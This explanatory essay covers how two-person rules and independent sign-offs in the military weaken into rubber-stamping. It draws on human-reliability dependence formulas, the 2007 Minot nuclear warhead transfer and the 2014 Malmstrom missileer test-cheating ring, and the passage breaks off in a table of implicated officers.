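# How dual controls decay into rubber-stamping in military organizations

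## What a second check is meant to do

A dual control is a rule that requires two people or two offices to check or approve an act. Armed forces rely on such rules where one person's mistake or malice could do severe harm, for instance in handling nuclear weapons, certifying submarines and aircraft as safe, or identifying a target before firing on it. Banks, hospitals and nuclear power stations also use them, and much of the research comes from those settings. The second check is meant to ensure that a fault has to get past two people instead of one. But the second person often comes to approve whatever the first one did, while the paperwork looks the same as it did when the check worked.

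### Forms of dual control

The strictest form of dual control is the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to be present, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. On American missile crews, for example, two officers must act together to launch. The rule mainly guards against sabotage and unauthorised acts, since nobody is alone with the weapon. The second person can also catch honest mistakes, but only if they know the task well enough to recognise them.

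Separation of duties means dividing a task so that whoever does the work cannot also approve it. For example, the clerk who orders goods does not approve the invoice, and US aviation rules require an airline's inspectors to be organisationally separate from the mechanics whose repairs they judge. This makes fraud harder and also helps catch ordinary mistakes, which people are poor at finding in their own work.

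In repeated verification along a chain, everyone who receives an item checks it again before passing it on. This is meant to catch errors, especially early ones that would otherwise go through the whole chain. But each person in a long chain has a reason to think that somebody else has already looked, so the chain can be less safe than it looks on paper. Crews at Minot air base made this assumption in 2007, when nuclear warheads left without anyone noticing.

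Independent sign-off is a check on judgement. A second office, with its own staff and superiors, examines the evidence and decides whether the act should go ahead. The first office may have followed every step correctly and still have talked itself into a bad decision because the deadline was close. The sign-off is useful only if the second office has the power to refuse.

### What a signature is worth

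A rubber stamp is an approval that the signer would have given whether or not there was a fault. The most important measure of a check is its catch rate, the share of real or planted faults that the checker detects. A pure rubber stamp has a catch rate of zero. Most decayed checks probably have a higher rate, because the checker would notice a missing page but nothing subtler.

Nobody can tell from the signatures what share of faults a checker catches. Suppose that one item in 1,000 is faulty and that checkers never reject a sound item. If a checker who catches 99 percent of faults signs for an item, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the checker signs without looking, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the signed form looks the same. Counting refusals helps only a little, because even a perfect checker has a 37 percent chance of seeing no faults in 1,000 such items,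 and so refusing nothing. To learn the catch rate, somebody has to plant known faults (seeded faults) and see whether the checker finds them, or wait for real faults to turn up later.

Even an electronic record that names the inspector doesn't prove that the inspector, or anyone, physically did the work. Quality Magazine, a manufacturing trade journal, made this point about aircraft after the Alaska Airlines door blowout of January 2024, in which four bolts were missing.

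An older example shows how little a completed check may involve. It comes from the draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) by Swain and Guttmann, two psychologists who had spent years studying errors in weapons production and reactor operation. At an assembly plant, certain bolts needed an "over-the-shoulder" inspection. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own copy of the procedures, then watch the meter on the wrench while the assembler tightened the bolt. Instead, the assembler called over a friend who was an inspector, and the friend asked him what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann estimated that the check, done properly, would catch nine in ten wrong settings.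 The way it was done, the assembler was working without any check, so an analyst who trusted the procedure would have understated the risk tenfold.

The inspector's question about the torque turned an independent check into a primed one. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, distinguishes the two in its review of research on double-checking in hospitals. In an independent check, two people verify the information separately, without sharing anything that could bias the second. In a primed check, the second person has already seen or heard the first person's result.

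### The arithmetic of two checkers

Two checkers might each miss 1 fault in 100. If they are independent, meaning the second is no more likely to miss a fault when the first has missed it, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. People add a second signature with this hundredfold gain in mind.

Swain and Guttmann called this kind of independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They used the term dependence for the degree to which the second checker is more likely to miss a fault because the first one missed it. For cases where no data exist, they offered analysts five levels of dependence to choose from. The formulas below are from Sandia National Labs' final edition of the handbook (NUREG/CR-1278, 1983). N is the second checker's miss rate if the first checker had no influence. The two right-hand columns assume that each checker alone misses 1 in 100 faults.

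| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | With N = 0.01 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

At high dependence, then, the second check roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

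All five formulas have the same structure, as Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method for predicting error rates). If d is the degree of dependence, the chance of a second miss is d + (1 − d)N. High dependence, where d is one half, can be pictured as the second checker repeating the first one's miss half the time and checking as well as usual the other half. For moderate dependence d is one seventh, and for low dependence one twentieth.

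When dependence is high, training the second checker therefore does little to fix a weak dual control. Cutting that person's own miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 only lowers the chance that they miss an error the first checker has missed from 0.505 to 0.5005. The same improvement in the first checker cuts the risk that both miss it tenfold.

A miss rate of 1 in 100 is also generous. Swain and Guttmann used that figure only for hands-on checks in which the checker takes a measurement. For routine monitoring, they estimated 1 in 10 with a checklist and 1 in 5 without written materials. When one person reads out the steps and checks the work while the other does it, they assumed that the reader misses half of the errors. They advised giving no credit for a third or later checker on a routine task, since such checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work.

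According to the draft handbook, dependence rises with closeness in time and space, and with similarity between the people in status, training and responsibility. The handbook illustrates this with a tax return. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it from the top again, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom makes it low but not zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. Waiting a day and redoing the sums without the old working makes the arithmetic close to independent, but someone who misread an ambiguous instruction on the form will most likely misread it the same way. And if the taxpayer gives an accountant a wrong but believable record of expenses, the error remains in the return even if the accountant's work is flawless.

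The smudged 3, the ambiguous instruction and the false record are all common causes, meaning single sources of error that defeat several checks at once. A second checker who uses a different source of evidence can catch these errors, while extra care with the same evidence helps little.

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that they chose the numbers by judgement, so it is unclear how far to trust them. They tried a logarithmic scale but dropped it because it gave implausibly low joint error rates. They also tried dividing the range into equal quarters, but even "low" dependence then raised the risk too much. They left out negative dependence, where a first failure makes the second person more careful or a rival is keen to find fault, because they thought it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. They built the model mainly for successive tasks by one person, then extended it to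 people checking one another.

Yang and Park report that analysts have kept using the formulas unmodified for more than four decades, although the handbook itself recommended revising the values as data came in. (In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model based on how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action.) Yang and Park's own preliminary estimates come from students starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20 percent to 100 percent. It tended to be lower when the two actions used different areas of the control display, which fits the point about separate evidence. But these estimates are weak support for any particular figure about a worker and a checker, because the same student performed both actions and each estimate rests on only one or two runs, out of 12 to 16, in which both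 actions failed.

So "1 in 200" is a convention, and nobody should quote it as a measurement. The general result is much more reliable because it follows from the structure of the formula. When a checker's own miss rate is small, even slight dependence between the checkers outweighs it. At 5 percent dependence, the lowest non-zero level, six times as many faults get past both checkers as independence would predict.

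### How added safeguards can backfire

Dependence between two checks only makes the second worth less than it seems, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that extra safeguards can leave an organisation worse off than before. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, for three reasons.

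Sagan's first reason is common-mode error. This includes the common causes discussed in the previous section, but also a worse problem, which is that each new guard is another person with access. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a force of fifty has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one who would. A second approver avoids this problem only if neither of the two can act alone. The next reason is shirking, which psychologists call social loafing. People put in less effort when they share a task, so two checkers may each rely on the other. The last reason is overcompensation. People who feel better protected take more risks, as when a commander accepts a tighter schedule because he trusts another office to catch whatever goes wrong.

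Swain and Guttmann had already considered and rejected something close to the shirking argument. They called it a misconception that workers who expect a check grow so careless that the organisation would do better without one, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied. They reasoned that the worker's errors would have to grow by more than the checker removes. If an independent checker misses 1 error in 10, it is hard to imagine the check doing net harm, because the worker would have to make ten times as many errors. At high dependence the checker removes only about half of the errors, so the worker would only have to make twice as many. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dependent the checks are, and Sagan's worry is most plausible where the second check has already become weak.

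*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security system that keeps adding guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent and could produce the effect, but the only evidence of how often real organisations suffer from it comes from cases.

### Drift, and the case of model releases

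Checks can also weaken through drift, in which daily practice gradually moves away from written procedure without anyone approving the change. The classic military study of drift is Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. A radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Written procedures included several safeguards against such a mistake, but practice had drifted from them. Army helicopters regularly entered the zone before the fighters had swept it, and they stayed on a different radio frequency. The last safeguard was a visual check by two pilots. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he saw two aircraft, and the leader took this as agreement. In Snook's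 account, each unit's shortcuts made sense locally and had done no harm for about three years. They led to the shootdown when the units had to depend on one another, because each assumed the others were still following the written rules.

Armed forces now face the same problem with a newer kind of approval. A model release is the decision to put a new or retrained AI model into use, for example software that picks out vehicles in drone video and has been retrained on another month of footage. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and a reviewer can't see this by reading the model's internal numbers, so approval has to rest largely on tests. One approval might come from the technical organisation that tested the model and confirms that it meets its requirements. The other might come from an operational commander, or a separate safety office, that accepts the risk of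 using it for a stated task. If both sign based on the same test report, they are in the same position as the accountant with the taxpayer's expenses, and neither will catch a believable error in the report.

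## Minot, 2007: how nuclear warheads left the base unchecked

On 30 August 2007, a US Air Force B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, about 1,400 miles away. The crew believed every missile under the wings was harmless. The warheads were not armed and the crew could not have launched them, but in an emergency they could have jettisoned the missiles without knowing what was inside. Nobody at either base noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

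The flight was part of a routine Air Force programme to retire the Advanced Cruise Missile. Crews at Minot replaced the warheads with inert payloads and sent the missiles to Barksdale. Six missiles hang on a pylon, a rack that crews store, tow and load as one unit, and a B-52 carries one pylon under each wing. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without. The Air Force called these trips "tactical ferry" flights and chose them over road shipment because they would finish the job in eight months instead of 24 and save 27,600 hours of work.

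Two investigations reconstructed what went wrong. The more detailed is Air Force Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (2007). Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses in September 2007, and the Air Force later released his findings with names and some passages blacked out. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, looked for deeper causes in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led the Board's inquiry.

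### A schedule that nobody read in full

Minot's munitions squadron planned its work a week ahead. On Wednesdays the section chiefs went through a draft schedule on PowerPoint slides, which a very junior airman had prepared. On Thursdays the munitions operations officer and a representative of each part of the squadron looked at the updated slides and signed a cover sheet approving the schedule. The schedule also included a detailed task list, called the "job breakout", but nobody presented it at the meeting, so the people signing approved a document they had not reviewed in full.

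The original plan for the 30 August flight paired pylons G2203 and G2377. The slides at the 16 August meeting listed both under the wrong standard set of tasks, one that left out some of the work needed for a ferry flight. Nobody noticed, and the representatives signed. Somebody in weapons maintenance then replaced G2203 with G2358, whose limited-life parts were closer to expiry. Raaberg concluded that the head of the section probably made the swap, which nobody approved or documented. The schedulers entered it in the job breakout but did not change the slides.

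From then on, the maintenance bay prepared G2358 and G2377 for the flight, while everyone who relied on the slides still expected G2203, which sat in its shelter with six warheads inside. On 22 August the slides for the following week again listed G2203, and the operations officer signed the cover sheet. The next day the squadron rushed through its last planning meeting because of a scheduled power cut. A man from the weapons handling section, which tows the pylons, wrote down G2203 and G2377 and then copied them onto a whiteboard in the section's office. The bomb wing's printed schedule, which the wing commander approved, also wrongly listed G2203. Raaberg contradicts himself on which pylon the squadron's own printed schedule listed, but he found that nobody in the squadron used that schedule.

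The slides showed two plausible pylon numbers, so reading them more carefully would not have helped much. To find the error, a signer had to compare the slides with the job breakout or with a record of what the maintenance bay had done, and the meeting included neither. Even a conscientious signer would almost never have caught this kind of fault.

### Twenty-two minutes in the shelter

On the morning of 29 August a handling team went to fetch the two pylons. The team's checklist included a form of the two-person rule. The first two people into a shelter had to check every missile in it before any other work began. For each missile, they had to shine a flashlight into a small diamond-shaped window to read the payload label, and confirm that the missile was undamaged, not leaking fuel and set to safe. The tow driver then had to verify the payload again before hitching the trailer.

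The team opened the first shelter at 8:20 and brought out G2377, which was correctly prepared. It opened the second shelter at 8:49, and by 9:12 G2203 was outside. According to the security log, the shelter had been open for 22 minutes. It held five packages, and Raaberg judged that the team could not have checked them all in that time. If each package was a full pylon, the team had 30 labels to read and 44 seconds for each missile. The Defense Science Board put the proper time for the initial verification at about 45 minutes. Meanwhile the driver had backed in his tractor and was hitching the trailer, which he was not supposed to do until the check was over.

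It is unclear what the team checked. Two members refused to give a statement, and the team's leader stopped answering questions during his second interview. In his first interview, he said he had told two colleagues to check G2203 while he and another man looked over the other four packages. He saw neither colleague with a flashlight or a checklist, so he asked whether the pylon was "good to go", and one of them said it was. But one of the men he named, who was new to the job, testified that nobody had given him this task and that he had never done it before. Raaberg found the newcomer credible. Even by his own account, the leader had accepted a colleague's word for a check he had reason to doubt.

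The driver towing G2377 admitted that he had skipped his check too, because he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry". He was right about that pylon, but because he had not looked, he would have been just as confident towing the other one.

Another clue was that G2377 had a sheet of paper on each side reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", while G2203 had none. Surveillance cameras photographed both pylons leaving the storage area this way. Raaberg called the team's failure to notice the difference "simply baffling". It is easier to understand because the signs marked the harmless load, so the only warning on the dangerous pylon was a missing piece of paper, which a busy crew can easily overlook.

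### The telephone warning

One person, the chief of the maintenance bay where crews prepared missiles for ferry flights, caught the mistake while there was still time to stop the move. That morning the assistant head of weapons handling mentioned to her by telephone that his team was fetching G2203. She told him at once that the pylon had not been through her shop and was not ready. He said he would get back to her. He then checked a ferry schedule on a shared computer drive and did not find G2203, which supported what she had said. But when he called the team leader at the shelter, the leader told him that he was looking at the wrong schedule and that the section chief had written G2203 on the whiteboard. The assistant head found the number on another schedule and on the whiteboard, decided that the leader was right, and let the move continue. He never called the bay chief back. Raaberg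 had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation immediately if he had.

The team leader, the second schedule and the whiteboard seemed to give him three confirmations. But the number on the whiteboard came from notes of the 23 August meeting, which came from the slides, and the slides were wrong because nobody had entered the swap. The team leader was himself relying on the whiteboard, and the second schedule very probably had the same origin, so all three repeated one error with a common cause. The bay chief had a different kind of evidence, since she knew which pylons her own people had worked on.

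Even accurate schedules could not have shown whether she was right, because her claim was about the condition of the missiles and a schedule shows only what someone plans to move. To test her claim, he needed someone to look through the little window with a flashlight or check the squadron's tracking software.

### Munitions control and the bomber

The next people in the chain also had access to that software. The munitions control centre had to authorise the tow, and Air Force rules made it responsible for knowing the status and location of every nuclear weapon on the base. Its program, MUNSCON, would have shown that G2203 still had warheads, but the controller gave permission at 9:25 without opening it. This could have been the most independent check of the day, because the controller was not at the shelter and the program did not draw on the slides. The program's entry for G2203 was correct,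 and when Raaberg wrote his report, MUNSCON still listed warheads in all six missiles that had flown to Barksdale.

The controller testified that controllers did not commonly verify a pylon's status when it moved, and that nobody had trained him to do so. His supervisor confirmed that he had never trained his controllers to do this, then invoked his right to silence. Elsewhere in the same report, Raaberg writes that the controllers had been taught and directed to use the program, but he does not explain the contradiction. The order for the ferry programme also required each pylon to travel with a build-up sheet listing the missiles and warheads by serial number, but nobody had put one in the package for G2203.

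According to U.S. Air Force briefing slides, a load crew worked on the bomber from 10:14 a.m. to 5:12 p.m. The crew confirmed that each missile was set to safe, but its manuals did not require it to identify the payload. The aircraft then stood on the flight line overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require there, because nobody knew they were needed. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton repeatedly told reporters that the weapons had been secure at all times, before conceding that security was not up to the desired standard.

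The aircrew from Barksdale arrived at 6:45 the next morning. The radar navigator had to check the payload and safe setting of all 12 missiles but looked at only one, on the right-hand pylon, G2377. The nuclear warheads were on the left pylon. All six missiles on a pylon had the same kind of payload, so checking one missile on each side would certainly have revealed the mistake, while checking a single missile chosen at random had only an even chance of doing so. Most of the witnesses agreed that if a spot check was acceptable at all, it had to include both pylons. The bomber took off at 8:40.

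The two investigations differ on how many people should have identified the payload before that point.

| Who | Required by Raaberg's account | Required by the Defense Science Board's account | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair opening the shelter | Yes | Yes | No reliable evidence that anyone read the labels on G2203 |
| Tow drivers | Yes | Yes | No check |
| Munitions control | Yes, from its records | Not listed | Permission without consulting the records |
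| Crew chief at the aircraft | Not listed | Yes | No check |
| Load crew | No | No | Checked safe settings only |
| Navigator | Yes | Yes | Read one label out of 12 |

The main disagreement is about the crew chief, the person responsible for the aircraft on the ground. In the Board's version, the crew chief verified the payloads before accepting the load from the tow team. Raaberg describes tow drivers who unhitched their trailers in front of the bomber and left, and mentions no such check. Newton's list of five procedural failures does not include one either. The Board acknowledged that its version came from directives, checklists and talks with senior officers, and might not match what teams did in practice. Since two official inquiries with months to study the rules came away with different lists, an airman at Minot could easily have assumed that someone further along was responsible for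 checking.

### Why the Barksdale ground crew caught it

The B-52 landed at 11:23 in the morning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008), it stood on the ramp for nine hours before a crew came to unload it as planned. The crew had removed both pylons by 8:37 that evening, and by 8:50 it had identified the warheads, reported them and set up security.

The Barksdale team identified the payload before towing the pylons to storage, a step its counterparts at Minot had skipped. Its members were also expecting 12 inert missiles, and they had even more reason for confidence because the load had supposedly passed every check at Minot. They still caught the error within minutes because they looked at the missiles themselves, so the expectation of a harmless load cannot fully explain why the earlier checks failed.

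Raaberg attributed the difference to the common schedule, training and discipline of Barksdale's maintenance units, and he believed they would also have caught the scheduling error. That is plausible, but neither investigation checked how often Barksdale crews actually read the labels. One success shows only that this crew followed the procedure on this occasion. The crew also had neither Minot's whiteboard nor a colleague vouching for the load.

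### How the safeguards had weakened

Several of the failures in August 2007 were established habits. Crews were supposed to finish the shelter check before any other work began. Over time, crews at the B-52 bases had started hitching the trailer during the check to save time. Some witnesses told Raaberg that in this "concurrent" way of working, drivers skipped their own check as long as they confirmed that somebody else had done one. These drivers asked a colleague instead of inspecting the missile themselves, so their check depended almost wholly on the first.

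Crews once marked inert pylons with placards on several sides and orange cones around them. By 2007, crews at Minot were using ordinary sheets of paper, and the Defense Science Board could find no written directive specifying exactly how to mark the pylons.

The most important check lost was the formal change of custody. Each time a bomber weapon passed from the shelter team to the tow team, the crew chief and then the aircrew, the recipient once had to physically verify the serial numbers and sign for them. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for intercontinental missile warheads. The stated reason was that missile warheads regularly leave the base by road, whereas bomber weapons moved only within the base, for exercises. That reasoning did not apply to a ferry flight to Louisiana, but the Air Force did not restore the requirement for it. Raaberg found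 a 1978 aircraft custody form still on the Air Force's website, though as far as he knew nobody used it.

The navigator's single look was also a habit. The navigator testified to having been trained only to spot-check, and some squadron members believed that spot-checking had become the squadron's culture. Raaberg traced the problem to training. Nuclear instruction at the B-52 school had been reduced to a three-hour computer course and one simulator session. The instructors assumed that crews learned the rest in their squadrons, while the squadrons assumed that the school had taught navigators to inspect every missile. None of the crew members who flew the warheads to Barksdale had ever touched a real cruise missile of either type.

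The Board also found that some crews did not take "verify" in their checklists to mean a physical check. For them, accepting a colleague's word could count as following the procedure. It also found that nobody above wing level had adequately reviewed or approved this drift.

### How far staffing explains the failure

Except for one sergeant in the handling section, Raaberg judged most of the people in charge of scheduling or supervision in the munitions squadron too new or incapable of doing their jobs. The production superintendent knew the plan thoroughly, but he was about to retire and had missed the most important meetings of the last few weeks. He had warned his superiors that his replacement was not up to the job, but they did not find anyone else. On 15 August the head of weapons maintenance missed the scheduling meeting, his assistant was on another shift, and the man sent in their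 place had no instructions. In the week of the flight, another stand-in took over a key post without having attended the previous week's meeting.

This largely explains how the swap got lost. An experienced superintendent comparing the bay's work with the slides would probably have noticed that the numbers differed. It explains much less of what happened on 29 August. The handling team had all its required positions filled and did not need more staff to check the missiles with a flashlight. The controller only had to open a computer program. The bay chief was competent and present, but her warning failed even though it was correct. Inexperience may explain the newcomer's conduct at the shelter, but not that of the more senior people around him.

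Minot sent a full crew on its ferry flights, but Barksdale's squadron chose to send the minimum that the flight manual normally required, so there was no second weapons-qualified navigator to help inspect the missiles. The pilot, an instructor, also lacked the nuclear qualification that the order for the programme required. One explanation Raaberg heard at Barksdale was that they were "only ferrying 'carcasses'". A second navigator would have helped, but if both had the habit of spot-checking and each picked a missile at random, they would still both pick from the harmless pylon one time in four.

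There is little evidence of general overwork. The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008), which covered the whole nuclear force, found that manpower in some aircraft units "may not be commensurate with total workload". Raaberg reported that people in the handling section often worked through lunch, but blamed this on an overbearing supervisor. Neither gives figures on vacancies or hours that would show whether Minot's munitions squadron had too few people overall or just too few who knew the work.

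### What the inspections had found

Minot's inspection record gave little warning. The bomb wing had passed 10 of its 12 major nuclear inspections since 1996. It failed one in 2003 because of improper missile loading, and got an unsatisfactory grade in 2004 for providing a faulty tractor to the missile wing that shared the base. Raaberg saw no downward trend. Barksdale's ground crew found the warheads, even though that base had a worse record, with a failure in 2000 over equipment handling and another in 2005 over several faults, including the way crews loaded weapons and controlled entry to shelters.

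One test result did point to the problem. On 25 June 2007, nine weeks before the flight, Minot's own quality inspectors gave a two-person handling crew an unannounced test on entering a nuclear shelter and checking the missiles inside. The crew failed. Its sergeant did the same job on the team that fetched G2203. Raaberg called this the "only sliver of a trend" in the records. The test was better evidence than a satisfactory grade from an expected visit, because it directly tested the step that failed in August and the crew had no notice, though one failure isn't enough to establish how often crews skipped the check.

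Units knew about their main inspections as much as 18 months ahead. The U.S. Air Force review found that this let commanders pick their best people and equipment. Raaberg wrote of an "A Team" that met the inspectors while the "B Team" stayed out of sight where possible. The grades therefore reflected the work of a unit's best people after preparation and were a poor guide to its routine work. In the review, leaders at nuclear bases split almost evenly on whether inspection results reflected their units' real abilities.

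Inspections had also become easier. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Welch testified that readiness inspections had shrunk until they no longer demonstrated readiness. Some required a wing to prepare only one aircraft. In earlier decades, the inspected unit had to prepare its whole share of the nuclear war plan, which tested far more of its people.

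### Isolated event or long decline?

The Air Force first explained the flight to the public as a one-off. Its own news story, Randolph's *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*, quoted Newton calling it "an isolated event". Newton used similar words throughout his press briefing, but also told reporters that adherence to weapons-handling standards had eroded at both bases. When one reporter objected that erosion sounded like a gradual decline, Newton answered that the incident was isolated. Senator John Warner made the same objection in a statement for the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying that the two conclusions seemed "at odds with each other".

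Some evidence supported the Air Force's position. An inventory of every nuclear weapon in its custody found nothing else out of place, and officials knew of no earlier breach on this scale. It is also plausible that the failures had a single cause. Everyone relaxed because they thought the load was inert, and they might have been far more careful with missiles they knew were armed. The Board accepted that this mistaken belief might explain the lapse.

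But the Board also interviewed other shelter teams, tow crews, load crews and aircrews, and found significant confusion among them about the rules for moving nuclear-capable missiles. One checklist covered these missiles, whatever their payload. A payload check exists to catch errors in the paperwork, so treating a load as inert before reading the label defeats the purpose of the check.

Coincidence is not a credible explanation either. If crews skipped each of the Board's four payload checks on one load in ten, and the lapses were independent, all four would fail together on one load in 10,000. But the ferry programme allowed for flights only every other week over eight months. It is far more likely that crews often skipped these checks, or that one person's lapse led to the next, and the testimony about controllers, tow drivers and navigators suggests both. Raaberg told the Senate that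 about 25 people had failed in their duties.

Both descriptions can be true. The scheduling error that put an armed pylon on the ferry list was rare. Skipped checks seem to have been common, but they did no visible harm as long as the list was right. The Air Force was describing how unusual the outcome was, while the Board was describing the condition of the safeguards.

The Board's larger claim was that the problems had developed over "more than a decade", as attention to nuclear weapons declined after the Cold War. Some evidence from before the event supports this. In 1995 a predecessor of the Board's task force warned that if the bombers' new command paid less attention to their nuclear mission, commanders and crews would also come to take it less seriously as experienced people left. Nuclear readiness inspections of bombers had already stopped for several years in the early 1990s. By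 the time of the Board's inquiry, B-52 crews and weapons handlers said they spent between 5 and 20 percent of their time on nuclear work.

Several of the Board's members had spent their careers in nuclear forces and had been asking for more attention to them for years, which is a reason for some caution. The end of the Cold War also can't be the whole explanation, because the intercontinental missile force went through the same period but kept its signed custody transfers and, in the Board's judgement, stayed tightly focused on its mission. Unlike the bomber wings, it had no conventional wars to fight. The case for a long decline is therefore strong for the bomber units but weaker for the nuclear forces as a whole.

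### The remedies

The Air Force removed several commanders, including the head of Minot's bomb wing, and temporarily barred about 90 people from nuclear duties. The wing lost its certification for nuclear missions until March 2008. Raaberg recommended no-notice inspections, a radiation check on any missile leaving the storage area, and a rule that two qualified people inspect every missile before a crew accepts an aircraft. He also wanted two commanders to approve any change to the munitions schedule. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009), the Air Force had by then closed 74 of the 107 unclassified recommendations from the three reviews, including two it judged impractical. It had introduced no-notice inspections as part of a tougher regime.

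The Defense Science Board proposed four procedural changes. One would again require a wing to carry out every task needed to prepare its full nuclear commitment during readiness inspections, so that a hand-picked team could no longer stand in for the rest of the wing.

Another recommendation was that the wing commander should approve any movement of a nuclear weapon or nuclear-capable cruise missile outside the storage area. This makes clear who is responsible, which the Board had found to be in doubt. But it is a weak check on the payload, because Minot's wing commander had already approved a schedule that listed G2203.

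The Board also wanted to restore the signed change of custody, with serial numbers verified at every handover. The value of this check depends on which numbers people have to read. A crew that compared only the pylon number would have found G2203, as the whiteboard led them to expect, and signed. If the form requires them to identify what is inside each missile, they have to look through the window, so they sign on the basis of what they have seen themselves.

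Finally, the Board recommended that the Air Force stop storing nuclear weapons in the same shelters as inert, test and training missiles. Air Force rules had allowed shared storage as long as units marked the difference. With separate shelters, the building where a crew collected inert missiles would contain no warheads, even if everyone forgot to check. The Air Force adopted the change in its revised maintenance instruction, which also required signatures for custody transfers within a wing.

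## Malmstrom, 2014: cheating under pressure for perfect scores

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared the answers to tests on launching nuclear missiles. Malmstrom's missile wing operates 150 Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missiles. Its launch officers, known as missileers, stand watch in pairs, and the two-person rule protects the missiles only if both officers know the job. The Air Force relied on monthly tests to show that they did.

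In the six years after the Minot transfer, the Air Force greatly tightened its nuclear inspections. Its demand for perfect results helps explain the cheating.

### More inspections after Minot

In March 2008 the Air Force discovered that it had mistakenly sent nuclear missile components to Taiwan about 18 months earlier. Admiral Kirkland Donald investigated, and his report for the Department of Defense concluded that inspections and internal audits had failed to resolve recurring deficiencies. He also found that missile units had not developed a strong habit of assessing themselves.

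The Air Force nevertheless responded to the two incidents with more and harder inspections, which some nuclear wings failed in 2008. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) quotes a former missile wing commander who recalled "exceptionally difficult inspections" whose results the Air Force published. Commanders had good reason to fear a bad result, because superiors typically removed squadron, group or wing commanders after a failure, according to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force officer.

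In 2010 the Defense Science Board's task force on nuclear weapons reviewed the nuclear force again, still under Larry Welch, who had led its inquiry into the Minot transfer. In April 2011 it judged that the tougher regime had restored discipline but that some of its practices had become counterproductive, and it advised the Air Force to inspect less.

Two years later, the Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013) reported better morale and fewer inspections by higher headquarters. It called the force "professional, disciplined, committed", but also criticized a "zeal for perfection". At one base, inspectors checking the records of people cleared for nuclear duty had declared a major finding because some stickers measured 1.5 inches instead of 2.

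The same month, the missile wing at Minot suspended 19 launch officers (Burns, 2014, *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*). An officer there wrote of "rot" in the unit and of the launch officers' poor performance in a March inspection. But General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, told other generals by email that Welch's briefing had given him no reason to suspect a "larger, hidden problem".

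The task force stopped gathering evidence in December 2012, so it could not have known about the March inspection. But by then officers at Malmstrom had probably been exchanging test answers for a year. The task force worked mainly by visiting units and talking to people, who had little reason to volunteer that they cheated. In November 2012 the commander of the missile force had already asked for help with job stress and dissatisfaction. That request led to a study by the research institute RAND, *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2015).

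In August 2013 Malmstrom's wing failed a nuclear inspection because security troops took too long to recapture a missile silo during an exercise, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014). The exercise exposed a real weakness because the troops had to perform the task in front of inspectors. The inspection did not uncover the cheating, which may have continued until November.

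### The ring and the published numbers

The Air Force found the cheating by accident when its Office of Special Investigations, which was looking into drug use by officers at several bases, came across test material on the phones of missileers from Malmstrom. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the commander of the Air Force's nuclear forces, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that four junior officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers in texts and pictures. Burns (2014) reports in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that investigators called them "the librarians". One text included a photograph of a classified answer. Officials first thought the cheating took place in August and September 2013, but the phones showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

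Wilson asked Lieutenant General James Holmes, from the Air Force's training command, to investigate. The published totals differ because the special investigators kept finding more people and passing their cases to Holmes or to the officers' commanders. The first figure, in Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, was soon far too low.

| Date in 2014 | Number | What it counts |
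|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | 34 | Officers implicated at the first announcement |
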